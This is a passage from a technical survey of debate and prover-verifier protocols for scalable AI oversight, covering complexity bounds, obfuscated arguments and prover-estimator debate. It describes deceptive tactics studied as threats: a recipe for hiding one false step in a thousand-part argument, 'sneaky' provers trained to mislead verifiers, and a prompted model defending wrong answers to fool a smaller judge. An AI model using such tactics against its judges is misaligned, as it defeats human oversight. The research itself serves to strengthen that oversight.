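In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues seek the same efficiency with two debaters. The task is a set of instructions that takes T steps, some of which require a person to answer a yes/no question. The debaters predict these answers, while the judge, a simple program, can ask an actual person. Whichever debater is honest must be able to win with little more work than the task takes, even against a liar with unlimited time.

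One example is a model that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, so every passage has to be right, but having a lawyer read every draft the model produces in training would be far too expensive.

Take the earlier contract with 500 passages, which is acceptable only if a lawyer would approve every one. The instructions are to ask about each passage in turn and keep a running verdict, which changes to "reject" at the first bad passage and stays there. The debate runs as follows:

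1. The proponent claims that the contract is acceptable. It writes out a record of the whole computation, with the 500 answers it expects from the lawyer and the 500 running verdicts.
2. The opponent points to one entry that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks only that entry, using the earlier entries on which it depends. If the entry is one of the lawyer's answers, the judge sends the lawyer that passage. If it is a running verdict, the judge checks the logic without asking anyone.
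4. The opponent wins if the entry is wrong, and the proponent wins if it is right.

Suppose the lawyer would reject passage 312. If the proponent wrote "approve" there, the opponent points to that answer and the lawyer reads one passage. If the proponent wrote "reject" but left the running verdict at "accept", the opponent points to the verdict and the lawyer doesn't need to read any passages. With a single prover, the lawyer would in effect have to read all 500 passages, because a verifier must check every answer when the result depends on all of them, as Chen and colleagues explain.

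An honest proponent always wins, because every entry the opponent could point to is correct. If the claim is false, the proponent's record must contain an error, because a record in which every entry followed correctly from the earlier ones would end in the true answer. The opponent can find an error by carrying out the instructions itself and looking for the first entry where the two records differ. All the earlier entries are correct, so the proponent's entry cannot follow from them.

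An honest debater runs the computation about once, no matter how much computation the liar does. A liar with exponentially more time can choose among more false records of the computation, but every false record has a first wrong entry, and the honest debater finds it in that one run.

This debate requires a judge who can look up single entries in a long record. If the judge has to read everything the debaters write, the debaters can keep the debate short by repeatedly halving the disputed part of the computation, as in the debate about counting primes, but with snapshots of the computation's memory in place of counts. A million steps take 20 halvings. The opponent has to rerun part of the computation each time, but each part is half as long as the one before, so the opponent's total work stays proportional to T.

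Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove the following bounds, where S is the memory the computation uses, ℓ is the length of a question to a person, and K measures how strongly the result depends on small changes in people's answers.

| People's answers | Form of the debate | Honest debater's time | Judge's time | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Halving | O(T log T) | O(S log T) | O(1) |
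| Fixed | Full record | O(T log T) | O(ℓ log T) | O(1) |
| Random | Full record with coin tosses | O(K²T log T) | O(K² + ℓ log T) | O(K²) |

O(1) means at most one question when the answers are fixed. The log T factor in the debaters' time comes from keeping track of the current position in the computation.

A training debate with fixed answers needs at most one human judgement, no matter how long the task is. After training, the models still debate, but nobody judges the debate. The system accepts the proponent's answer unless the opponent objects.

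### When people disagree

Two lawyers may read the same passage differently, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also model an answer as the reply of a randomly chosen person, with some probability of "yes" for each question. This raises again a problem that Irving and colleagues had left open, that a dishonest proponent could choose the random events to suit its claim.

The debaters solve this by tossing the coins together. At each step the proponent states the probability p that the next entry is 1. Each debater then picks a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's choice. They add the two numbers, drop the whole-number part, and write 1 if the result is at most p. As long as one debater picks at random, the result is random too, so a liar cannot bias it.

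The liar can still misstate p, so the opponent may stop the debate at any step. The judge then asks many people that step's question, and the proponent wins if the share who answer "yes" is close enough to the stated p. If the opponent never stops the debate, the last entry determines the winner.

Suppose a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and it excludes a study because of a methodological flaw. It states that three quarters of human raters would see a clear flaw. If the opponent disputes this, raters look at that one study, and the judge compares the share who see a clear flaw with the model's figure.

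A poll can't detect a very small misstatement, and a liar could make one at every step, so the theorem needs a limit on how much these errors can add up. A computation is K-Lipschitz if changing the probability of each answer by at most δ changes the probability of the final result by less than Kδ. Asking one random member of a population has a K of about 1. Asking 1,000 people and reporting whether the number of "yes" answers is odd has a K of about 1,000. If everyone is certain to answer "no", the number is never odd, but if each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of answering "yes", it is odd 43 per cent of the time.

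For any computation with T steps, K is at most of order T. The number of human answers grows as K², so the debate saves work only if K grows more slowly than √T. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a result which depends on tiny errors means little, much as Chen and colleagues argue about robustness, but a contract with one bad passage is an exception to both arguments.

The constants are also large. In the published protocol, the judge collects 192·d²·ln 100 answers to a single disputed question, where d is 150K rounded up. This is about 20 million answers even when K is 1. The honest side is guaranteed to win only 60 per cent of debates, so Hoeffding's inequality implies that reducing the error to 1 per cent by majority vote would take about 230 debates. A tighter analysis could probably lower these figures a great deal, since a poll of 400 people can estimate a percentage to within about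 five points. The version of the proof that Brown-Cohen and colleagues checked in the proof assistant Lean uses different constants.

An honest proponent also has to be accurate. In the proof for K = 1, it predicts the share of "yes" answers at every step to within 1/1,200, or less than a tenth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be assuming AI models know more about human judgement than they do, and they do not settle whether less precise predictions would be enough.

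### Which tasks the guarantee covers

Limiting the honest debater to polynomial time narrows the guarantee to computations whose full record has polynomial length, so people could in principle check all of it. Debaters with unlimited computing power can also settle claims whose records are exponentially long.

Instead of writing the instructions in advance, a researcher could ask a model to plan the caffeine review and justify each step. The plan and its justification then serve as a certificate, and the debate is about whether a long, careful human check would approve them. The honest debater still needs only polynomial time to argue about the plan, not counting the time it takes to find a good one.

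T can also be far too large in practice. Suppose a question splits into q smaller questions, each of those splits into q more, and so on for d levels. *Doubly-efficient* debate could settle the original question with one human judgement, but *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* points out that the debaters' time would be of order q^d. With ten questions at each split and twelve levels, q^d is a trillion. A debater that cannot work through all the smaller questions may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the wrong step.

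### Counting the bits a judge reads

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) measure the judge's work by the number of bits it reads. Let f be a function that takes n input bits and returns 0 or 1. Its debate query complexity, DQC(f), is the smallest number of bits that a judge has to read in a debate where the honest side can always force the right verdict. The count includes bits of both the input and the debate, and the judge may use what it has read to choose where to look next. The debaters have unlimited computing power and can write as much as they like.

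If a circuit with s two-input gates computes f, then

DQC(f) ≤ log₂ s + 3.

In the proof, the proponent claims that the output is 0 and writes down the value of every gate. The opponent claims that the output is 1 and writes the number of one gate. The judge reads that number, the gate's claimed value and the gate's two inputs. The opponent wins if the value does not follow from the inputs, or if the gate is the output gate and its claimed value is 1. Otherwise the proponent wins.

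If the true output is 0, an honest proponent writes the true values, and the opponent cannot win by naming any gate. If the true output is 1 and the proponent writes 1 at the output gate, the opponent can name that gate. If the proponent writes 0 there instead, some gate must be wrong, because correct values at every gate would give an output of 1.

A circuit with three gates can test whether exactly one of x and y is 1. Gate 1 computes "x or y", gate 2 computes "not both x and y", and gate 3 outputs 1 if gates 1 and 2 both do. When x is 1 and y is 0, all three gates output 1. A proponent who claims that the circuit outputs 0 might list the gate values as 1, 0, 0. The value for gate 3 follows from the other two, but the value for gate 2 is wrong. The opponent names gate 2, and the judge sees that gate 2 should output 1 when its inputs are 1 and 0.

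A debate is pointless for a circuit this small, since the judge could just read x and y. With 2²⁰ gates, or about a million, a gate number takes 20 bits. The judge reads those 20 bits, one claimed value and two inputs, for a total of 23 bits out of a record of over a million. The honest debaters only have to evaluate the circuit, so they don't need unlimited computing power for this bound.

### Why log n bits are enough, and necessary

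The same method reduces how much the judge must read in any debate. In the debates that decide PSPACE, the judge runs in polynomial time, so a circuit of polynomial size m can compute the verdict. After the original debate, one debater writes out the value of every gate in that circuit, and the other points to an error. The judge then reads at most log₂ m + 3 bits, which is O(log n).

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that the converse holds as well, which gives an exact characterisation:

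PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}.

PSPACE/poly is the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and a polynomial-length advice string, which may depend on the input's length but not on the input itself. The advice is necessary because the definition of DQC allows a different judge for each input length. For the converse, consider a judge that reads a·log₂ n bits for some constant a. The value of each bit can determine which position the judge reads next, so across all possible debates it can read fewer than n^a different positions. The debaters can skip every round that the judge never reads, which leaves a debate of polynomial length, and the advice string can list which positions the judge reads and how it decides.

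Counting places also gives a lower bound. A judge that reads ℓ bits can reach at most 2^ℓ − 1 places. If f depends on all n input bits, each of them must be among those places, so ℓ must be greater than log₂ n. For example, whether a string of 2²⁰ bits contains an odd number of ones depends on every bit, so the judge must read at least 21 bits. A circuit of 2²⁰ − 1 gates can compute the answer, so the judge needs to read at most 23. Without debaters, the judge would have to read the whole string.

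Letting the judge toss coins hardly reduces the number of bits it must read. If f depends on every bit, then for each position i there are two inputs that differ only at i and have different values of f. The debaters can produce the same debate for both inputs, with one side honest in each case, so the judge can tell the inputs apart only by reading bit i. For any fixed coin tosses, a judge that reads fewer than log₂ n − 3 bits can reach fewer than n/8 positions. It misses more than 7/8 of the positions and gets at least one input wrong in each missed pair, so it errs on at least 7/16 of these inputs. An error of at most 1/3 therefore requires reading at least log₂ n − 3 bits.

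Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that the judge needs only around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. This is close to the minimum, but their proof does not guarantee it for every problem in PSPACE. For example, if the original judge's circuit has n³ gates for an input of n bits, the bound for n = 2²⁰ (about a million) is 63 bits.

It would be hard to prove that any efficiently solvable problem requires the judge to read many more bits than the minimum. If a problem in NP had a debate query complexity (DQC) of at least log₂ n + 6, every circuit for it would need at least 8n gates. After decades of work on circuits, the best lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite for an explicit problem is about 5n.

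### What the counts leave out

Most of the 23 bits for a million gates only specify which gate the judge should look at. A person could follow a link to the disputed step, and the whole check would feel like one question. This is why the number of human judgements can stay constant in doubly-efficient debate while DQC grows with log n.

Neither count reflects how hard a question is. Checking one gate takes a moment, but deciding whether a contract clause is enforceable could take a lawyer a day. The lawyer may have to read definitions and cross-references elsewhere in the contract that the clause depends on. In the bounds for doubly-efficient debate, this material increases ℓ, and therefore the judge's time, but the clause still counts as one question. *Debate is efficient with your time* leaves questions about human values, and debaters with limited computing power, as open problems.

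*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the theorems on doubly-efficient debate treat human judgements as defining what is correct, so they also leave out mistakes by the judge. A liar can try to exploit such mistakes by steering the debate to a step that the judge gets wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask whether debate could still work when the human judge is wrong on a limited or random set of questions, but leave the question open.

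Wrong verdicts also harm training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) considers debaters who do not know exactly how the judge decides and must learn it. For each new question, the debaters propose an answer, hold a debate and see the verdict but not the true answer. In some cases, opposing debaters cannot learn the right answers at all, while cooperating debaters make only a fixed number of mistakes.

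Lechner and colleagues construct, for every constant d above 1, a problem that the best deterministic learner can learn with d mistakes if every verdict is right. If k verdicts are wrong, every learner makes at least on the order of d·k mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each guess except in k corrupted rounds, it makes about k mistakes, plus terms that grow more slowly. A judge who is wrong in 1 per cent of debates could therefore leave the models wrong on much more than 1 per cent of questions, no matter how long they train.

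## Arguments whose flaw neither side can find

When an argument is too long for an honest debater to work through, the debater may know that the conclusion is false, perhaps from its own calculation, without knowing which step to challenge. An argument is obfuscated if both debaters know that it has a flaw but neither can locate it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) write that debate needs a solution to this problem, among other things, before it can reliably reward the right behaviour in training.

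### How the problem came to light

Barnes and Christiano ran into obfuscated arguments while testing debate on people (*Debate update*, 2020). Their debaters argued over physics questions before judges who had passed a critical reasoning test but had missed at least one easier physics question.

At first, dishonest debaters could dodge questions or change what their words meant between rounds. Barnes and Christiano responded with a fixed format in which each debater supports its answer with smaller claims, the next round is about one of those claims, and whoever wins the last round wins the debate. They also added cross-examination to stop debaters from shifting their meaning. Nobody can copy a human debater, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier rounds answered the questions in the debater's place.

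A dishonest debater could still hide one false claim among many plausible ones. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could do this for every physics question they were studying, and the resulting argument looked no different from an honest one. They report no success rates and had not systematically tested whether other experts would find the flaws, so it is unclear how often the tactic would beat a strong opponent.

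### One flaw in a thousand parts

Barnes and Christiano also give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. It picks a statement A that nobody in the debate can settle, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. A implies F.

The claims "A" and "A implies F" together prove F, which is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second is true because a false statement implies anything. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false. Exactly one of the two claims is therefore false, and finding out which one requires determining whether A is true.

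The debater can split any part G again by picking another uncertain statement B. It claims that B implies G, and that if "B implies G" is true, then so is G. Both claims are true if G is true, and exactly one is false if G is false. After ten rounds of splitting, the liar's argument has 1,024 parts, exactly one of which is false. The liar doesn't have to write them all out, because it only splits the part that its opponent challenges, so it needs only ten uncertain statements for the whole debate.

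If an argument has 1,000 parts, one of them flawed, an opponent that picks a part at random finds the flaw on average once in 1,000 debates, and the liar wins the rest. It would take about 3,000 debates to have a 95 per cent chance of catching the liar even once.

A judge who rejected every long argument in which all the parts have to be right would also reject many honest ones. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of two honest physics arguments and had already reached about 30 claims in each. A dishonest opponent can answer an honest argument of 1,000 parts just as an honest opponent would answer an obfuscated one, by saying that each part is probably right but that there is a mistake somewhere. If the judge then checks one part and finds it correct, this is almost no evidence either way, because a sound argument passes the check with probability 1 and an argument with one flaw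 passes with probability 0.999.

Sometimes the honest debater can explain why nobody has found the flaw. For example, a liar might claim that a 617-digit number, which is the product of two secret primes, is prime because it has no factor below some value X and none above it. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. An opponent that could always tell which half of such a claim was false could keep halving the range until it found a factor, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for finding one on an ordinary computer.

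Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so an opponent's failure to name one means little, but that a mistake in the short proof behind the test would be easy to spot. In physics, an expert's suspicion may rest only on having solved many similar problems, which makes the suspicion hard to justify to a layperson.

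### The premise that fails

The proof that debate can decide any problem in PSPACE assumes an opponent with unlimited computing power. Such an opponent could factor the number, or settle A and B, and go straight to the false part. An opponent limited to polynomial time may be unable to do this.

Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a model's compact concepts would let it navigate arguments that are exponentially long in human terms. They now think that if the debaters run in polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA, the class of claims that a coin-tossing verifier can check from one written message. Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscation by making the proponent write out every step that a person might have to judge. This doesn't work when there are too many steps to write.

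### Separating human limits from machine limits

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) models the problem with two oracles. The human oracle gives human judgements, and the machine oracle gives the debaters' intuitions, such as patterns a model has learned from its training data. Each can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". The machine oracle contains all of the human oracle's knowledge and more. The paper also assumes that any answer from the machine oracle can in principle be worked out in a longer series of steps that people can judge.

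Suppose a task takes 1,000 machine judgements, and justifying each one takes 1,000 steps small enough for a person to judge. A full record that people could check would have a million steps. In a recursive debate, the proponent writes out only the 1,000 machine judgements, the opponent disputes one, and the proponent expands that one into its 1,000 smaller steps, writing 2,000 steps in total instead of a million. The opponent then disputes one of the smaller steps, and a person judges it.

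This works if the opponent can recognise a wrong machine judgement. But the proponent can fill its record with questions to which the machine oracle answers "I don't know", and invent answers to them. If one invented answer is false, the opponent can find it only by expanding all 1,000, which again takes a million steps. This failure would not appear in a model with a single oracle that always answers "yes" or "no", because that model could not separate questions that are hard for people but easy for a machine from questions that neither can answer.

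Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting the opponent test whether the proponent can really answer such questions. In the example with primes, the opponent would multiply two primes it chose and ask a fresh copy of the proponent about the factors. The opponent already knows the factors, so it can show when the copy's answer is wrong.

For some questions, however, nobody can prepare a convincing test. For example, a proof-of-work puzzle asks for an input that makes a cryptographic hash function produce a required kind of output, and the only known way to create a random-looking puzzle with a known solution is to solve one. The copy could also admit that it doesn't know. Brown-Cohen and Irving could not say precisely when two questions are similar enough for that admission to count against the proponent.

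### Prover-estimator debate

In June 2025, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a different protocol, in which the opponent never has to locate a flaw. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a corrected version. One debater, the prover, argues for an answer. The other, the estimator, only states probabilities:

1. The prover answers a yes/no question, and the estimator states the probability p that the right answer is "yes".
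2. The prover says whether p is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the question into q smaller ones, with a rule that derives the main answer from theirs.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller answers, including how they depend on one another. It may say, for example, that exactly one of the parts is false and that each is equally likely to be the one.
4. A trusted random draw picks a set of smaller answers according to those probabilities. The rule turns them into a main answer M, which is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".
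5. The prover chooses a smaller question on which it contests the estimate. The next round is about that question, and the estimator's probability for it becomes the new p.
6. After d rounds of splitting, a person answers the last question. Call this answer O.

The game is zero-sum, so the table gives only the prover's payoffs. Let a be +1 if the prover called p too low, −1 if it called p too high, and 0 otherwise. Let r be a fixed number below 1.

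| Stage | Payoff to the prover |
|---|---|
| Start | r^(d+1) if a random draw with probability p of "yes" matches the prover's answer, otherwise 0 |
| Round k, counting down from d to 1 | r^k · a · (M − p) |
| End | a · (O − p) |

The stakes rise by a factor of 1/r each round, so that being caught late costs more than any earlier lie gained.

In the obfuscated argument with 1,000 parts, the estimator sets p to 0 because the conclusion is false. It also reports that exactly one part is false, which gives each part a probability of 0.999. The prover gets nothing at the start, and nothing in the first round either, because M is always 0 there and so agrees with p.

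Finally, the prover contests the estimate for one part as too low. If the prover has no idea where the flaw is, it gains 0.001 with probability 0.999 and loses 0.999 with probability 0.001, which averages zero. Contesting the estimate as too high also averages zero. Under the old rules, the same dishonest prover won 999 debates in 1,000.

### The stability condition

A dishonest estimator can use the same tactic against an honest prover. Suppose all 1,000 parts are true, but the estimator says that exactly one is false. Its estimates agree with one another, and each is wrong by only 0.001, so the prover gains only 0.001. With r = 1/4 and one round of splitting, an honest estimator would have lost 1/16, so the estimator loses less by lying.

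Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover's argument to be stable, which means that small errors about the parts can cause only a limited error about the whole. Let z* be the list of correct answers to the parts, and let z be a random list drawn from the estimator's probabilities. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every way of choosing those probabilities,

Pr[zᵢ ≠ z*ᵢ] ≤ ε for every part i implies Pr[M(z) ≠ M(z*)] ≤ ρε.

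Suppose the main claim is that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and 66 of them do. A majority is 50, so the verdict changes only if at least 17 of the 66 are wrong. If each is wrong with probability at most ε, the expected number of wrong ones is at most 66ε. By Markov's inequality, the probability that 17 or more are wrong is at most 66ε/17, or about 3.9ε, so the argument is stable with ρ = 4.

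If only 50 papers supported the assumption, one mistake would overturn the verdict, and ρ would be 50. For the argument in which all 1,000 parts have to be true, ρ is 1,000.

Setting r to 1/ρ removes the incentive to lie. In the case with 66 supporting papers, an honest estimator pays 1/16, or 0.0625. Suppose a dishonest estimator gives the main claim, which is true, a probability of 0.2. This reduces its average payment at the start to 0.0125. If it then gives honest estimates for the papers, M is 1 and the prover collects ¼ × 0.8 = 0.2. If it makes the papers' estimates agree with its lie, stability means that at least one of them is wrong by 0.2 or more. The prover contests that estimate and collects at least 0.2 when a person reads the paper. Either way, the dishonest estimator pays at least 0.2125 in total.

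The 2025 version defined stability differently, and its main theorem contained an error. That definition limited how far the estimate for each part could be off given the answers to the earlier parts, but it did not account for errors that affect many parts at once. Suppose each of the 66 papers has a 0.1 probability of error. If the errors are independent, 17 or more occur about once in 5,000 times. If the estimator makes its errors in groups of 17, the verdict changes 39 per cent of the time. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and corrected the theorem by limiting only each part's overall probability of error, as in the formula above.

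### What the theorems guarantee

The theorems cover questions whose correct answer, whether "yes" or "no", has a proof that a polynomial-time checker can verify with the help of human judgements. This is the overlap of NP and coNP, with a person as the oracle.

- **Completeness:** if an honest prover can answer every part and find a ρ-stable way to split each question, its expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful the estimator is.
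- **Soundness:** for every prover, some estimator limits its average payoff to c/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here c is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by computing more.

A prover that is right 80 per cent of the time can therefore score only about 80 per cent of what an honest prover is guaranteed. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the prover answers almost every question correctly if it commits to its best strategy and the estimator then gives its best response.

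Soundness does not depend on stability. If the prover has only unstable arguments, the protocol may reject a true answer, but it still gives no reward for a false one. This failure is safe, but it leaves part of the original problem unsolved, because Barnes and Christiano wanted to tell honest long arguments from obfuscated ones, and the protocol rejects both. Most mathematical proofs are unstable, because one wrong step invalidates them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking the mathematical parts with a proof assistant such as Lean and keeping debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

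The bound on the estimator's work contains a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts a question splits into. This factor is 512 for three parts but about 10⁸⁹ for 99 papers, so the prover would have to group the papers into smaller questions. Splitting into a few parts can still be stable. If three pieces of evidence all support a claim and any two are enough, ρ is 1.5. Over 12 levels, ρ^d is then about 130, while the argument has 3¹², or 531,441, final parts.

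A more basic difficulty is that the proof shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof constructs it by starting from uniform probabilities and correcting them whenever a test that uses the prover's own abilities can distinguish them from the truth. Few corrections are needed, so the estimator is compact. But each correction requires knowing the truth, which could take exponential time to compute, so training would have to find the estimator some other way. AISI's researchers suspect that no faster general construction exists, and list proving this as an open problem.

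### A simpler protocol, and a limit

The protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, does not need such an estimator. The prover gives a definite answer to every part, and the opponent calculates ρ for those answers. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the prover loses. Otherwise the opponent picks a part at random, with weights from the same calculation, and the debate moves to that part.

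Suppose the prover says that 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption when fewer than 50 do. At least 17 of the 66 claims are then false, so a claim picked at random from them is false more than a quarter of the time. In general, each round moves from a false claim to another false claim with probability at least 1/ρ, so a person who judges the claim reached after d rounds catches the lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, that probability is at least 1 in 64, so about 300 debates give a 99 per cent chance of catching the lie. Checking everything would take 99³ judgements, nearly a million.

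The opponent has to understand how the argument fits together, but it doesn't have to know which parts are wrong. The guarantee also holds for each question, whereas soundness in prover-estimator debate holds only on average.

The new protocol covers the same stable arguments as before. Li, Xun, Chen and Brown-Cohen prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Even if an honest opponent helps and the checker can see the whole argument, the checker needs on the order of ρ^d human judgements, counting the opponent's predictions of them. For an argument with 1,000 parts that must all be true, a checker with an error of at most 1/3 needs at least 334 judgements. A checker that asks too few questions would probably miss the altered answers, as with the odd-or-even computation.

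The bound assumes that the final questions are all different and that the checker knows nothing else about the answers. A protocol might avoid this bound by exploiting some regularity in human judgement or the fact that a liar's computing power is also limited. The 2026 work therefore made the stability condition easier to use without weakening it.

### Whether real arguments are stable

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that stable arguments exist when enough independent evidence supports each human judgement. AISI's researchers note that it is hard to tell whether pieces of evidence are independent or come from one source. They also expect most real arguments to contain at least one fragile step. For example, a debater might first have to define a vague question, and a mistake there would undermine all the evidence that follows. The theorems for prover-estimator debate assume that such steps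 are known to everyone, which AISI's researchers consider unrealistic for debates in ordinary language.

An early attempt to train models on the protocol did not get far enough to test the condition. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained Llama models with one to eight billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about long passages, and used larger language models in place of the human judge. In the main run, which used the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent, with no clear upward trend, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate from a larger model, the smaller claims had drifted away from the claims they were supposed to support.

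Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what gradient-based training can learn, and argue that scale is not the main cause. Their runs are too small to show this. The prover in the main run received at most 20 updates, and they list model size and shallow debates among the limitations. They planted no hidden flaws, so the experiment does not measure resistance to obfuscation. They do not regard it as refuting the theory.

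## What happens when provers and judges are trained models

Soundness in an interactive proof limits how often the verifier accepts a false claim from any prover, including provers that nobody has built. Nobody knows how to prove such a limit when the verifier is a large trained model, so experimenters can only measure how often it accepts false claims from the provers they have trained or prompted. Similarly, the theorem about debate assumes optimal play, but real debaters use the strategies they learned in training, which may not be optimal.

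Such measurements are coarse. If a verifier gets through n independent tests without a mistake, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 clean tests that bound is about 0.1 per cent, and it applies only to the prover and mix of questions tested. By contrast, Arthur can make his chance of error in the Coke and Pepsi test as small as he likes by repeating it, and this holds for any taster.

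Most experiments report accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right. Accuracy combines completeness and soundness and averages over questions. Repetition helps a verifier that is right 95 per cent of the time if its errors are random, but not if the prover can fool it every time on a fixed 5 per cent of questions.

### Training only the prover

One way to keep the theorem's guarantee is to use a fixed, hand-written verifier instead of training one. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (2024), Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum train what they call a self-proving model, which answers a question and then proves the answer to such a verifier. The model can learn from transcripts of proofs that the verifier accepted, or by trial and error with the verifier's decisions as its reward.

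The test problem is finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30, the model answers 6 and also gives two more numbers, −1 and 3. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor is larger than 6. A model that answered 12 would fail the first check because 12 does not divide 30. A model that answered 3 could not find two numbers that pass the second check, because adding multiples of 84 and 30 always gives a multiple of 6.

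No model can pass this check with a wrong answer, however the training turns out. Soundness is therefore the standard kind, as Chen and colleagues note, but completeness is weaker than usual because it holds only for typical inputs from some distribution. The only effect of bad training is that the model fails to prove correct answers.

The method needs a task that already has a proof system. For common divisors, a single written certificate is enough, and no conversation is needed. Nobody has hand-written a verifier for whether a lawyer would approve a contract, so the method doesn't apply to that task.

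### Training the verifier too

Anil, Zhang, Wu and Grosse introduced prover-verifier games in 2021 for cases where the verifier also has to learn. Both players are neural networks. The verifier earns reward for correct verdicts, and the prover earns it for convincing the verifier, whether or not the claim is true. The prover sends one message, and then the verifier decides. In *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025), Hammond and Adam-Day prove that the best strategies in this game do not always form a valid proof system, even for a problem that has one.

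Hammond and Adam-Day's own version allows many rounds and adds the verifier's worst error on any true claim to its worst error on any false claim, whereas ordinary training minimises the average error over a set of examples. They use these two worst-case errors because completeness and soundness are limits on them. The verifier also commits to its strategy first, choosing the one that does best when the prover gives its best reply. The outcome is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. If a problem has a valid proof system, a pair of strategies forms one exactly when it is an approximate equilibrium of this game.

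The theorem turns the design of a proof system into a training problem, but that problem is still hard. The worst case may not be among the training examples, and a low average error guarantees a low worst-case error only if the problem is regular enough. The prover would also have to find its best reply each time the verifier changed, which gradient-based training can only approximate. Hammond and Adam-Day propose methods for both difficulties but do not test some of the more advanced ones.

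Their first experiment tests whether a verifier can tell if two graphs are isomorphic, using 10,000 random graphs with about ten vertices each. The verifier is a graph neural network, which repeatedly updates its description of each vertex using the descriptions of neighbouring vertices, much as colour refinement does. Limiting the number of updates can make the task too hard for the verifier alone. The baseline is the same verifier paired with a prover that sends random messages. With a trained prover and several rounds, the verifier learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly, and the gain was largest for verifiers too weak to solve the task alone. Debate, the one-message game and a version with two cooperating provers brought no improvement.

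Hammond and Adam-Day attribute the success to a simple strategy. The verifier picks a random vertex in one graph, and if the prover can return a similar vertex in the other, the graphs are probably isomorphic. This works on their random graphs but is not sound in general. For example, a verifier that judged similarity by colour refinement would accept a hexagon and a pair of separate triangles as isomorphic. The protocol with a hidden coin does work for every pair of graphs.

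In the second experiment, the verifier checked whether a Python program met a written specification. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. The provers were GPT-4o models and the verifiers were GPT-4o-mini models, and both were fine-tuned for eight rounds on their own successful attempts. Every protocol did somewhat better than a verifier trained alone. The multi-round protocols with one prover and with two cooperating provers did best, raising accuracy by about 11 per cent.

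Hammond and Adam-Day also ran each test item ten times and counted the items on which the verifier was wrong every time. This count is closer to soundness than average accuracy is, because repetition would not help on those items. Most protocols beat the lone verifier on this measure, and the one with two cooperating provers did best. The test used only the provers from training, so the count doesn't measure how the verifier would do against a new prover with a better trick.

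The 11 per cent gain may also be partly due to a weak baseline. The fine-tuning kept only attempts in which the verifier was right, which pushed an already cautious lone verifier towards rejecting nearly everything. When the experimenters replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the true answers, accuracy rose a lot for the lone verifier but changed little on average for the interactive protocols.

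### Provers that try to deceive

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI scaled up the one-message game in 2024. They trained a "helpful" prover to write correct and convincing solutions to school mathematics problems, a "sneaky" prover to write wrong and convincing ones, and a small verifier to tell them apart. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, the helpful prover became more accurate during training, and the verifier became harder to fool. The main aim was to make solutions easier for people to read.

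*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reproduces this training with other models and some changes, such as giving the sneaky prover the correct answer. The helpful prover's accuracy eventually began to fall, as it had in the original experiment. Training a prover to write checkable solutions apparently interferes with training it to write correct ones. In the paper's alternative, a separate model solves the problems, and accuracy did not decline.

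By the fourth round of the reproduction, the sneaky prover could no longer match the helpful prover's scores, even after eight passes through the training data, and the experimenters stopped. The verifier may have become robust, or the sneaky prover may just have been bad at misleading it, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* tests soundness more directly, with prompted models instead of trained ones. The questions were graduate-level science problems from GPQA Diamond. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the correct answer and had to defend a wrong one for up to twelve rounds against the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, which did not know about the deception. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. When Sonnet was also told to keep up a convincing defence and that the verifier was a smaller model, the number rose to 18, or 9.1 per cent,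 though the difference could be due to chance. Both rates are below the textbook limit of one third, but they cover only these two ways of lying, and a prover trained to win might do much better.

### Debates about a text the judge cannot see

In some debate experiments, the debaters have evidence that the judge cannot see. In others, the judge sees all the evidence but lacks the skill to evaluate it.

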